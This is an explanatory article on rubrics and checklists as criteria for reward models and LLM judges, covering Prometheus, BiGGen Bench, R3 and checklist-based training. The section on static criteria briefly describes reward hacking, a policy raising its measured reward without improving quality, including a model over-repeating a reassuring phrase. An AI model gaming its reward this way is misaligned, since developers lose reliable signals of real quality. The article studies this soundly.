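# Rubrics and checklists as evaluation criteria for reward models: what they cover and what fixed criteria miss

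## What a rubric adds to a reward model

A reward model scores a language model's responses, or picks the better of two, and developers use these judgments to train the language model further. It usually returns only a number. A rubric is a set of written criteria, such as "gives the date" or "admits uncertainty", that the reward model checks a response against before scoring it. Since about 2023, researchers have produced rubrics in bulk, mostly by having other language models write them, in the hope that training will reward more than general helpfulness. The main objection is that criteria fixed in advance leave out the reasoning a particular task requires, though the strength of this objection depends on what was fixed and when.

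### Learning a score from comparisons

No program can compute whether an email or a piece of advice is good, so developers ask people. People often find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write the ideal one, so the standard training data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt for OpenAI's InstructGPT. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs.

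The reward model is a language model altered to output one number. Training fits it so that the gap between two scores predicts the label, under an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. A's predicted chance of winning is 50% when the two responses have equal scores, 73% when A's score is 1 point higher, and 95% when it is 3 points higher. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself.

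The InstructGPT contractors also answered yes/no questions about responses, including whether a response satisfied the constraint in the instruction and whether it contained a hallucination. The reward model's training formula uses none of these answers. If two people prefer the same reply, one because it is accurate and the other because it is friendly, they produce identical data, and the model has to infer the reason from thousands of such comparisons. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the labels are also noisy.

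A judge is a language model, prompted or specially trained, that evaluates a response in words before it gives a score or a choice. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, lists the common set-ups: the judge compares two responses, grades one alone, or grades one with a reference answer (a model solution). Because part of the judge's standard is in its prompt, a developer can change that standard by editing a sentence, whereas a reward model that outputs only a number would need new preference data. Judges have known biases, however: they tend to favour long responses, responses in a certain position and their own output, and they do badly on problems they could not solve themselves. A judge's preferences can also train a model, in which case the judge is a reward model too, and Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *JudgeBench* that this use is blurring the line between the two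 kinds.

### From scores to a trained model

In the classic method, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the policy's starting version. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

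*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Training makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the starting model. A rubric can therefore influence DPO only by determining which response in a pair is labelled "chosen".

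*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt (64 in that paper). GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average responses more probable and below-average ones less probable. If the reward is a sum over criteria, a criterion that every response meets adds the same amount to each score, so subtracting the average removes its effect.

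### Criteria, rubrics and checklists

A criterion is one written standard. A rubric is a set of criteria, possibly with weights or a description of each score level, and a checklist is a rubric whose criteria are all yes/no questions. Rubrics come from the marking of schoolwork. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls yes/no criteria "atomic" because the judge decides only whether a response meets each criterion, not how well. Aggregation is the rule that combines the separate verdicts into one reward. In the simplest version, given in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), the reward is the sum of each criterion's score multiplied by its weight.

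An invented example shows why the choice of criteria matters. A user who reported broken heating on 3 March wants an email to the landlord that is under 150 words, cites the date of the report, and asks for repair by Friday. Here are two replies.

> **Reply A.** Dear Ms Hale, I hope you are well. I am writing about the heating in my flat, which is still not working. I would be very grateful if you could arrange a repair as soon as possible. I am at home most evenings and happy to let someone in. Kind regards, Sam

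> **Reply B.** Dear Ms Hale, The heating is still broken. I reported it on 3 March. Please have it repaired by Friday. Sam

A judge might plausibly mark them like this, first with a general four-item rubric and then with a checklist for this one prompt:

| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful (1–5) | 5 | 4 |
| Honest (1–5) | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless (1–5) | 5 | 5 |
| Clear (1–5) | 5 | 5 |
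| Is it an email to the landlord? | yes | yes |
| Is it under 150 words? | yes | yes |
| Does it give 3 March as the date of the report? | no | yes |
| Does it ask for repair by Friday? | no | yes |

A scores slightly higher than B on the general rubric because of its warmth, but B leads four to two on the checklist. A strong judge using the general rubric may well reread the request under "helpful" and mark A down for the missing date, whereas the checklist requires the judge to check for it. The checklist still misses faults outside its four items. An email that met all four and called Ms Hale a crook would get full marks, and the general rubric would probably work better in that case.

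### Where written criteria came from

The field began with lists much like the general rubric. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, gave Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and asked human raters about one rule at a time. Raters agreed more on specific questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.53 on whether a dialogue broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general. Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a language model judge harmlessness by comparing two replies against one principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, then tried a single principle, roughly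 "do what's best for humanity", and concluded that general and specific principles both had value.

In *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 graded about 256,000 responses from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A reward model trained with these separate grades agreed with human preferences 71.0% of the time, averaged over four datasets, against 69.9% for one trained with single overall grades. The gain is small and could instead come from GPT-4 seeing four responses side by side when it gave the separate grades but only one at a time when it gave the overall ones. A judge grading instruction-following would at least go back to the landlord request to look for the date, but would still have to work out the list of things to look for.

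*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) varied the criteria by instruction rather than using a single list. The researchers defined twelve skills, including logical correctness, factuality and conciseness, and had a language model pick the three most important for each instruction. For the 89 hardest instructions, the model also drafted case-specific checklists, which the researchers pruned by hand. They argued that the abilities a response needs vary too much between instructions for a fixed set of metrics to be practical. Researchers were thus objecting to fixed criteria soon after they began using them. FLASK was used only to evaluate models, but later work used instruction-specific checklists as the training reward.

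### Three things called "static"

The complaint that rubrics are static runs together three complaints, and an answer to one of them can leave the others standing.

A **fixed rubric** applies the same criteria to every prompt, whether the task is an email, a proof or a recipe. The objection that rubrics miss what a particular prompt requires is strongest here, because a list written for all prompts can't include a detail such as whether an email mentions Friday. Defenders of fixed rubrics have to rely on the judge to supply whatever the list leaves out.

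A **prompt-specific rubric** does mention Friday, but it can still be static in the sense that somebody wrote it before seeing any responses. The objection is then that its author may not foresee every error. Suppose a third reply adds "as I said when I phoned you twice last week", which the user never claimed. The four-item checklist has no item on invented facts. Anyone who had read that reply would have added one, but the checklist's author had seen only the request.

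Criteria can also be static because nobody changes them while the policy trains. Even if they work well at first, after enough training every reply meets them, so they no longer separate one reply from another, and any remaining faults are ones they don't mention. The policy may also learn to raise the measured reward without improving the quality it was supposed to track, which is called reward hacking. Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model too long against their principles, and it began telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in answer to most hostile prompts. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old number-only reward model may also become inadequate as the policy changes, and its remedy was to keep retraining the reward model on the policy's newer output.

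An **adaptive rubric**, which its makers revise after seeing responses or as the policy changes, addresses the second and third complaints. But the standard then changes over time, and Shan and Shao list feedback loops and drifting criteria among the risks.

Surveys classify rubrics differently. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026) calls a rubric static if it was made before training or from the prompt alone, which puts the landlord checklist in the same class as "helpful, honest, harmless, clear". Shan and Shao separate fixed principles, prompt-specific rubrics and self-evolving rubrics. Their division is more useful here because a finding against fixed principles is only weak evidence against a prompt-specific checklist like the landlord one.

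### Two meanings of coverage

"Coverage" is also ambiguous. It can mean the range of criteria a judge is able to apply, which is the kind of coverage Prometheus, a 2023 judge trained on a thousand synthetic rubrics, was designed for. It can also mean the share of one prompt's requirements that the criteria include. On the landlord prompt, the checklist includes all three explicit requirements (length, date, deadline), while the general rubric includes none. Even a judge that can apply an enormous range of criteria has little to work with if its rubric is four vague words. Here, "range" refers to the first meaning and "coverage" to the second.

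Coverage in the second sense is hard to measure because it needs a denominator, the total number of requirements. Explicit requirements are easy to count, but the user leaves others unstated, such as that the email should be civil and invent nothing, and two people would list different ones. Glaese and colleagues made an early measurement by asking raters to provoke Sparrow into any kind of harm, then checking the results against the specific rules. At least 19 of 566 dialogues, about 3%, contained harms that no specific rule covered, though the researchers had never aimed for a complete set of rules. The figure is a minimum, since it counts only what the raters thought to try. It is also weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use, because the raters were trying to elicit harm.

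### What the general benchmarks measure

Most claims that one reward model or judge beats another rest on a few public tests.

- *RewardBench* (2024) measures how often a model prefers the better of two responses to a prompt, across chat, reasoning and safety. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models a higher score there went with worse results after training.
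- RewardBench 2, from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, mostly asks for the one right response out of four, over 1,865 prompts in six domains. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor. The top model at publication averaged 84.1% but managed only 66.3% on precise instruction following, the domain closest to the landlord email.
- JudgeBench measures whether a judge can tell a correct answer from a subtly wrong one, in 350 pairs spanning knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Tan and colleagues showed each pair twice with the order swapped and counted contradictory verdicts as errors.

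The two RewardBench tests are still used for judges that work from rubrics, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on both. All three benchmarks grade only the final preference, not whether the judge's criteria mentioned what the prompt required. A judge that picks Reply B because it is shorter therefore gets the same score as one that picks it after finding the date.

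## Training a judge on a thousand synthetic rubrics

A checklist for the landlord email is useless to a judge that can't follow it. In 2023 GPT-4 could mark text against new criteria, but it was closed, its owner could change it at any time, and scoring sixteen models on 1,000 prompts could cost over $2,000. Open models were much worse judges. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) tried to pass GPT-4's skill on to a small open model by training it on a very wide range of criteria, hoping it could then handle new ones. Judges have improved a great deal since, so the scores are out of date, but the experiments are still useful evidence of how much a written criterion helps a judge.

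### Building the Feedback Collection

The researchers started the training data, the Feedback Collection, with 50 rubrics they wrote themselves. They showed GPT-4 four of these at a time, asked it to invent another, and then had it paraphrase the new rubric so that the judge would be trained on similar criteria in different words. After ten rounds they had 1,000 rubrics. For each one, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions for which the rubric would be relevant, along with reference answers that deserved full marks.

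GPT-4 then wrote five responses to each of the 20,000 instructions, one for each score from 1 to 5, and explained every score in a few sentences of feedback. The 100,000 responses were split evenly across the scores, so a judge would gain no advantage by always guessing the same one. The prompt also required each response to have as many sentences as the reference answer, because judges tend to favour longer responses.

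GPT-4 received a score, such as a 3, and then wrote a response to fit it, so nobody assigned the scores by reading the responses. The rubrics also came before the requests, which GPT-4 invented to suit them. A developer normally starts with a request, such as the landlord email, and has to work out what to check. Prometheus therefore got a lot of practice at applying criteria but none at choosing them.

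Kim and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama 2's chat model, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on this mapping:

(instruction, response, rubric, reference answer) → (feedback, score), where score ∈ {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}

The model writes its feedback first, so the score can draw on it. Each rubric is a single criterion with a description of every score level. One from the test data asks, "Can the model's response be understood by a non-expert in the subject?" Its levels, slightly reworded, are:

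| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Full of jargon; a non-expert can't follow it |
| 2 | Explains some things but still leans heavily on jargon |
| 3 | Fairly clear, though a non-expert could struggle in places |
| 4 | Mostly understandable, with a few complex terms |
| 5 | Completely clear to a non-expert, with no need for jargon |

An instruction for this rubric asked for an explanation of photosynthesis that a middle school student could understand. The response called photosynthesis a "biochemical reaction" and gave chemical formulas, while the reference answer compared plants to little chefs gathering ingredients. GPT-4 and Prometheus both gave the response a 3.

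### Why the test scores differ so much

The best-known result is Prometheus's agreement with nine crowdworkers who scored responses to 45 instructions, each with its own rubric. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with theirs, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. GPT-4 reached 0.882 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.392. With only 45 items, the 95% interval around 0.897 runs from roughly 0.82 to 0.94, so the test can't show whether Prometheus or GPT-4 agrees more closely with people. The researchers also left out coding and mathematics, the tasks on which a judge most needs to solve the problem itself.

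The crowdworkers preferred Prometheus's written feedback to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time, mostly because they found GPT-4's too general. One published example makes this result look less impressive. The question is which way a man is facing if, just after sunrise, he stands facing a pole whose shadow falls to his right. The answer is south, but the response under review gave east. GPT-4's feedback gave the right direction and Prometheus's gave west, yet the annotators marked GPT-4's down as too abstract.

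A larger set of tests used GPT-4's scores as the standard. For these, Kim and colleagues added a control: the same 13-billion-parameter model trained on only the 12 broad rubrics of FLASK, a skill-based evaluation from earlier in 2023. The last column shows how closely GPT-4 matched its own original scores when it scored the same responses again.

| Test | Untrained model | 12 broad rubrics | Prometheus, 1,000 rubrics | GPT-4 |
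|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench, unseen rubrics | 0.450 | 0.454 | 0.860 | 0.743 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.211 | 0.307 | 0.466 | 0.925 |
| MT Bench | −0.020 | 0.417 | 0.473 | 0.952 |
| FLASK | 0.265 | 0.517 | 0.467 | 0.835 |

On Feedback Bench, the control gained almost nothing from its training, while Prometheus nearly doubled the untrained model's correlation. Kim and colleagues read this as evidence for training on a wide range of rubrics. But Prometheus also beat GPT-4, even though GPT-4 had written every response. The researchers had made Feedback Bench the same way as the training data, so the "correct" score for each response was the one they had told GPT-4 to aim for, and Prometheus had already trained on 100,000 examples of responses GPT-4 wrote to a target score. New rubrics don't remove that advantage, and Prometheus scored 0.860 on them, compared with 0.861 on rubrics from its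 training set.

On the other tests, the judge's correlation drops to about 0.47. It beats the control by 0.16 on Vicuna Bench and 0.06 on MT Bench, but trails it by 0.05 on FLASK, whose twelve rubrics the control was trained on. Training on a wider range of rubrics does seem to help on unfamiliar material, though much less than Feedback Bench suggests, and training on twelve rubrics close to the task can work better than training on a thousand others.

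Even these smaller gaps don't cleanly measure the effect of rubric range, because the control also had fewer training examples (30,000 instead of 100,000), different instructions, and responses from ordinary chatbots. Kim and colleagues explained that they couldn't swap broad rubrics into the Feedback Collection because GPT-4 had written each instruction around its rubric. A fairer control would have used a dozen of the thousand rubrics and generated many more instructions for each.

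The original 13-billion-parameter judge also agreed less with people in a later test. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) compared its scores with human scores on FLASK and found a correlation of 0.449, half the figure first reported. A newer GPT-4 reached 0.679 with the same human scores.

### What the rubric and the reference answer each contribute

The most informative experiment in the first study retrained the 7-billion-parameter judge several times, leaving out one ingredient each time. The results are again correlations with GPT-4's scores.

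| Training | Feedback Bench, seen rubrics | Feedback Bench, unseen rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

On unseen rubrics, removing the rubric lowers the judge's performance by 0.10, and removing the reference answer lowers it by 0.22. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a judge without help has to find out what matters for the instruction, work out a good answer, and then assess the response. A rubric provides the first of these and a reference answer provides the second. A judge that has the rubric but can't solve the task may therefore still miss errors in the response.

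This happens in another of the published examples, where the task was to write a C++ program that counts how often a particular word occurs in a file. The rubric explicitly named correctness. The program overwrote the target word with each word it read and then compared that word with itself, so it counted every word in the file. GPT-4 found the bug, but Prometheus praised the program as correct and efficient and gave it a score of 5.

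However, the table probably understates the rubric's value. GPT-4 wrote each reference answer to earn full marks on the rubric, so the answer reveals the criterion. A judge that sees plants compared to chefs can guess that simplicity counts. The instructions also hint at the criterion, since each training rubric came with 20 instructions made to fit it. That may be why removing seen rubrics lowered the result by only 0.02. On Vicuna Bench, where the prompts came from elsewhere, the drop was about 0.10 without the rubric and 0.11 without the reference answer. The table has no result for a judge retrained without both, which would settle the question.

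Other evidence points to judges using the reference answer in place of the rubric. Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025) dropped reference answers from their experiments in *SPRI* because they noticed that judges often relied on them and overlooked the rubric. In Kim and colleagues' tests on FLASK, removing the reference answer lowered the larger Prometheus 2 judge's agreement with people from 0.555 to 0.411. GPT-4's agreement fell much less, from 0.679 to 0.616, as one would expect if a stronger judge can work out more of the answer itself.

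This matters for training a policy, because somebody has to supply a reference answer for every prompt. A reference answer would add little for the landlord email, because the criterion "Gives 3 March as the date of the report" already contains the answer and the judge only has to search for it. For the man and the pole, "concludes that he is facing south" also gives the judge the answer, but with a criterion such as "reasons logically" the judge has to solve the problem itself. As criteria become more specific to a task, they become more like reference answers.

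Kim and colleagues tested Prometheus as a reward model without reference answers. It scored the two responses in a pair separately, rescoring tied pairs until the scores differed. On HHH Alignment, a set of 221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the 13-billion-parameter version gave the higher score to the response people preferred 79.2% of the time. The same model without training as a judge did so 73.8% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 88.7% of the time. Kim and colleagues left training a policy on these scores to future work.

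### Judging pairs, and averaging two judges

Prometheus could only score one response at a time, whereas DPO and most reward models learn from pairs. The 2024 successor, Prometheus 2, can do either. Its second mapping is:

(instruction, response A, response B, reference answer, criterion) → (feedback, A or B)

The same pair of replies can have different winners under different criteria, which an ordinary preference label can't capture because it marks only one reply as better overall. In the landlord example, Reply A should win on "is friendly" and Reply B on "gives the landlord what she needs to act".

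Kim and colleagues built their training data from the Feedback Collection. They formed all ten possible pairs from the five responses to each instruction and labeled the response with the higher assigned score as the winner. GPT-4 then wrote new feedback comparing the two responses in each pair. The resulting Preference Collection has 200,000 examples over the same 1,000 criteria, but without descriptions of the score levels.

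The obvious next step, training one model on both datasets together, worked poorly. With Mixtral 8x7B as the starting model, the average correlation with GPT-4's scores over three tests was 0.595 after joint training, against 0.625 after training on single scores alone. The researchers got better results by training two judges separately and then averaging their weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour:

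θ_final = α × θ_d + (1 − α) × θ_p

Here θ_d is the weights of the judge that scores single responses, θ_p is the weights of the judge that compares pairs, and α sets the balance between them. Both judges must start from the same model so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Prometheus 2 uses a variant that, before merging, discards a random share of each judge's changes from the starting model and scales up the rest.

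The merged judge reached a correlation of 0.670. On three sets of human preferences, it picked the right response 79.2% of the time on average, compared with 75.3% for the jointly trained judge and 75.4% for one trained only on pairs. Averaging two judges of the same kind did not help, so the benefit seems to come from mixing the two formats. Kim and colleagues had no firm explanation for why merging beats joint training.

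Prometheus 2 was clearly better than the first Prometheus. Its agreement with human scores on FLASK was 0.555, about halfway between its predecessor's and GPT-4's. It also clearly benefited when the test resembled its training data, scoring 0.898 on Feedback Bench while GPT-4 scored 0.753.

On Auto-J Eval, another set of human preferences, Prometheus 2 picked the preferred response 80.0% of the time when it saw both together, but only 66.5% of the time when it scored each one separately and the higher-scored response counted as its pick. GPT-4's accuracy fell further, from 83.1% to 54.3%. A judge that compares pairs well may therefore be a poor source of the separate scores that methods like GRPO need.

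### Criteria written for each test item

After varying the judge in all these experiments, the same group built BiGGen Bench, a test in which they could vary the criteria. *The BiGGen Bench* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) describes 765 items covering nine abilities, such as planning, tool use and predicting what other people believe. Each item has its own reference answer and five-level rubric. One rubric's criterion is whether the response predicts that Emma will talk Max out of breaking a castle by reminding him of his own past experience.

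People wrote only some of these rubrics, though they are often described as hand-written. Eighteen of the researchers and ten native speakers of other languages wrote the first items, of which 385 survived review. GPT-4 generated roughly as many more from those examples, and the researchers checked them and revised or discarded the weak ones.

Kim and colleagues compared the item rubrics with a broad rubric covering helpfulness and similar qualities, and with FLASK's domain-level skills. Judges agreed best with people when they used the item rubrics. More surprisingly, they did worse with the domain-level rubrics than with the broad one. Zhan and colleagues reran the comparison with other judges and no reference answers, on 2,780 responses with human scores. Their correlations with people were:

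| Criteria given to the judge | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Prometheus 2 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How well does the response address the instruction?" | 0.377 | 0.386 | 0.307 | 0.311 |
| Broad rubric | 0.416 | 0.421 | 0.273 | 0.289 |
| Domain-level rubric (FLASK) | 0.358 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.294 |
| Rubric for the item | 0.550 | 0.556 | 0.367 | 0.386 |

Moving from the broad rubric to the item-specific one adds about 0.13 for the two stronger judges and a little under 0.10 for the two weaker ones, which is good evidence that covering the particular task matters. The domain-level rubric did poorly, which suggests that extra detail doesn't help if it is the wrong detail. A broad rubric at least lets a capable judge consider what the item is about. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, had found with FLASK that finer criteria helped. Kim and colleagues suspect the results differ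 because FLASK matched its skills to instructions they naturally suited, while BiGGen Bench began with the items.

Some of the gain from item rubrics may have little to do with coverage. The rubric about Emma and Max contains the expected answer, so it partly replaces the reference answer that Zhan and colleagues had removed. And if the people scoring BiGGen Bench used each item's own rubric, as the crowdworkers for Prometheus did, a judge given the same rubric would agree with them more closely even if the rubric was poor.

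The choice of judge matters about as much as the choice of criteria. Prometheus 2, which was trained on a thousand rubrics, scored 0.386 with the best criteria, and GPT-4o mini scored higher with the broad list. Training on the same kind of material can narrow the gap. After further training on GPT-4's feedback, a version of Prometheus 2 reached 0.577 in Kim and colleagues' own test, about the same as Claude 3 Opus (0.578), though GPT-4 Turbo scored higher (0.623). All of these judges did comparatively badly on tool use and on predicting other people's beliefs.

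### Open judges after Prometheus

Prometheus 2 can score a response from 1 to 5 or choose between two responses, but its developers admitted that it was not built for checklists. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of open judges that also give yes/no verdicts. They call R3 "rubric-agnostic" because it accepts any rubric the user supplies, though it still needs one.

Their method relies more on selecting examples than on having many of them. They picked 20,000 varied examples from over 4 million in 45 existing datasets and added rubrics where there were none. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, then judged each example. They removed examples where its verdict disagreed with the known label, leaving about 14,000 with worked reasoning. They then removed every example that a small model got right five times out of five, which left about 4,000.

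The table compares the results with those of older judges and general models from OpenAI. FeedbackBench is the Prometheus family's own benchmark, and its column gives Kendall's tau, a correlation based on rank order. The last column gives accuracy on yes/no questions about whether an answer to a science or mathematics problem is right.

| Judge | RewardBench | FeedbackBench | Science and maths, yes/no |
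|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 71.6% | 0.79 | 56.5% |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 80.6% | – | – |
| Qwen3 14B, no judge training | 88.7% | 0.67 | 93.2% |
| R3, built on Qwen3 14B | 89.6% | 0.72 | 94.8% |
| o4 mini | 91.8% | 0.65 | 95.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.8% | 0.62 | 96.5% |

M-Prometheus, a multilingual successor from 2025, was trained on about 480,000 examples. On RewardBench it scored nine points higher than Prometheus 2, but eight points lower than an ordinary open model of the same size with no training as a judge. R3 added only about one point to that open model's score, but it raised a weaker starting model, Qwen2.5 7B, from 74.1% to 85.2%. Most of the progress since Prometheus therefore seems to come from better general models, and specialised training now makes the most difference to weaker ones.

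Small general models from OpenAI were still slightly ahead of R3 on two of the three tests, and newer and larger models would probably widen that lead. On the third, FeedbackBench, the order almost reverses, with Prometheus 2 first and GPT-5 mini last. Anugraha and colleagues took this as a sign that Prometheus is specialised to that test. The same specialisation produced the 0.860 in 2023.

R3 also tests how much rubrics contribute. Without rubrics in training, its accuracy fell from 90.2% to 87.9% on RewardBench and from 83.5% to 76.3% on RM-Bench, a harder test of preferences. Without the worked reasoning, it fell further, to 82.6% and 71.2%. As with the first Prometheus, the judge gained more from help with solving the task than from being told what to look for.

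These tests give little evidence of whether R3 can follow any rubric. Its rubrics for pairs and yes/no questions were standard templates in three wordings, and a judge can do well on RewardBench by picking the response most people would like. Anugraha and colleagues point out that every test example has a rubric or prompt R3 had not seen, so they had no familiar rubrics for comparison. A more direct test would show a judge the same two responses, such as the friendly and the informative landlord emails, under criteria that favour opposite winners, and check whether its choice changes.

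R3 was useful for training a policy. Anugraha and colleagues used it with DPO to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The model's score on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 15.7 to 23.5. Training the same model with a reward model more than three times R3's size raised its score to 23.3. On MT Bench, it scored 6.20 with either reward model. With another version of the larger reward model, it scored slightly lower on WildBench, at 22.8, but higher on MT Bench, at 6.38. GPT-4.1 mini graded the responses in both tests. There was no run with R3's rubrics removed, so the improvement can't be credited to the rubrics.

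## Checklists written for each instruction and used as the reward

Researchers first split instructions into yes/no questions to test models, and later used the answers to train them. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) had experts break 500 instructions into 2,250 questions and scored a model by the share its responses satisfied. Human raters agreed with each other more on these questions than on scores from 1 to 5, especially for the harder instructions. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gave each of 1,024 real user requests a checklist of five to ten questions, but only to guide an overall judgement. The judge's prompt, reprinted in *WildFeedback* (2024), includes a warning not to limit the assessment to the checklist. TICK (2024) has a language model write the questions from the instruction alone and scores a response by its share of yes answers. Zhou and Tan (2026)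 later reimplemented TICK in *AutoChecklist*.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used such checklists for training, a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF). Unlike the R3 experiment, theirs included a policy trained on the same judge's scores without a checklist, so the results are better evidence of what the criteria add.

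### Writing 130,000 checklists

The obvious way to get a checklist is to show a language model the instruction and ask for one, as TICK does. For the landlord email, this would probably produce questions like the four about the recipient, length, date and deadline. Viswanathan and colleagues worried that such a list might only repeat the instruction. Their definition requires that a response be acceptable if and only if the answer to every question is yes, so a checklist can't leave out anything that would make a response unacceptable.

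In their alternative, four models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters first answer the instruction, some much better than others. A 72-billion-parameter model then reads the answers and lists the ways a response could fail. This partly addresses the complaint that people who write criteria before seeing any responses can't foresee every error. If one of the small models had claimed that Sam phoned twice last week, the checklist could have included a question about invented facts. The policy may still develop faults during training that none of the four models showed.

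The 72-billion-parameter model also gives each question an importance weight from 0 to 100. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong without weights. One response correctly answers "Canberra" but breaks two style criteria, while another gives a wrong answer in the required style. If the three criteria count equally, the wrong answer wins by two to one. With weights of, say, 100 for correctness and 20 for each style criterion, the right answer would get 100 out of 140 and the wrong one 40.

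To compare the two ways of writing checklists, Viswanathan and colleagues rated checklists of both kinds for 50 of the easier InFoBench instructions and had GPT-4o rate them for all 500.

| Quality | Researchers: direct | Researchers: from responses | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: from responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows naturally from the instruction | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
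| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| One thing per question | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Judged the better checklist (%) | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

The two sets of ratings disagree on comprehensiveness, which here means coverage. The researchers rated the checklists written from responses 8 points higher, whereas GPT-4o rated them about 4 points lower. If the researchers' figures are shares of the 50 checklists, 8 points is a difference of four checklists. The instructions may also explain the disagreement. InFoBench's hard half averages more than six requirements per instruction, and a list of observed failures could omit a requirement that all four small models met. A model working from the instruction alone would copy that requirement into its checklist.

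GPT-4o's ratings may also be unreliable, because it judged the checklists by reading them. Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and asked a language model which version was better. The model picked the original only 40% of the time when it read the rubrics, but 91% of the time when it compared responses written to satisfy each one. So neither set of ratings shows whether looking at responses improves coverage. The researchers' ratings do suggest that it makes the questions easier to answer, since far fewer of them cover two things at once.

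After removing conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Viswanathan and colleagues used responses to write checklists for 130,000 of the remaining instructions. They later released the resulting dataset as WildChecklists.

### From checklist to preference pair

The policy generates two responses to each instruction, and the 72-billion-parameter model scores them one question at a time. The questions are yes/no, but the model gives a number from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times for each question, and averaging the scores reduces noise.

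Language models are unreliable at some simple checks, such as counting letters. For these, a model also writes a short program, provided that it is confident the program can check the requirement exactly. "Is it under 150 words?" suits a program. "Does it ask for repair by Friday?" doesn't, because there are too many ways to ask. The program returns 100 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and its result counts as much as the judge's average. In symbols:

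sᵢ = jᵢ if there is no program, or (jᵢ + vᵢ) / 2 if there is one

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here jᵢ is the average of the judge's 25 scores on question i, vᵢ is the program's score of 0 or 100, wᵢ is the question's weight, and R is the response's overall score.

One of the published examples asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" The checklist has two questions, both with a weight of 100: whether the text is in Spanish, and whether it is an accurate and complete translation. One response is "¡Hola, ¿cómo estás?" and the other is a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments. They received these scores:

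| Scorer | Translation | Jumble |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, a reward model that outputs only a number | 25.5 | 0.0 |
| Judge without a checklist | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Program | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Judge with the checklist | 95.2 | 0.0 |

The table has only one judge score per response, so suppose that it applies to both questions and that the program checks only whether the text is in Spanish. The translation then gets (95.2 + 100) / 2 = 97.6 on the first question and 95.2 on the second, so R = 96.4. The jumble gets (0 + 100) / 2 = 50 on the first and 0 on the second, so R = 25.

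The program was clearly wrong about the jumble. One sample program in the paper accepts a text as containing Arabic if it has a single Arabic character, and a similar test for Spanish would explain the mistake. Averaging the program's result with the judge's score reduces the effect of the error. More surprisingly, the judge gave the jumble full marks in all 25 samples when it had no checklist, although the same model gave it zero when it had specific questions to answer.

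Finally, Viswanathan and colleagues kept for training the 40% of pairs whose responses differed most on at least one question. They labelled the response with the higher R "chosen" and trained the policy with DPO. The scores and weights therefore affect only which pairs are kept and which response is labelled "chosen". Selecting pairs by their overall difference instead worked about as well. Under either rule, results fell sharply when the researchers kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest differences.

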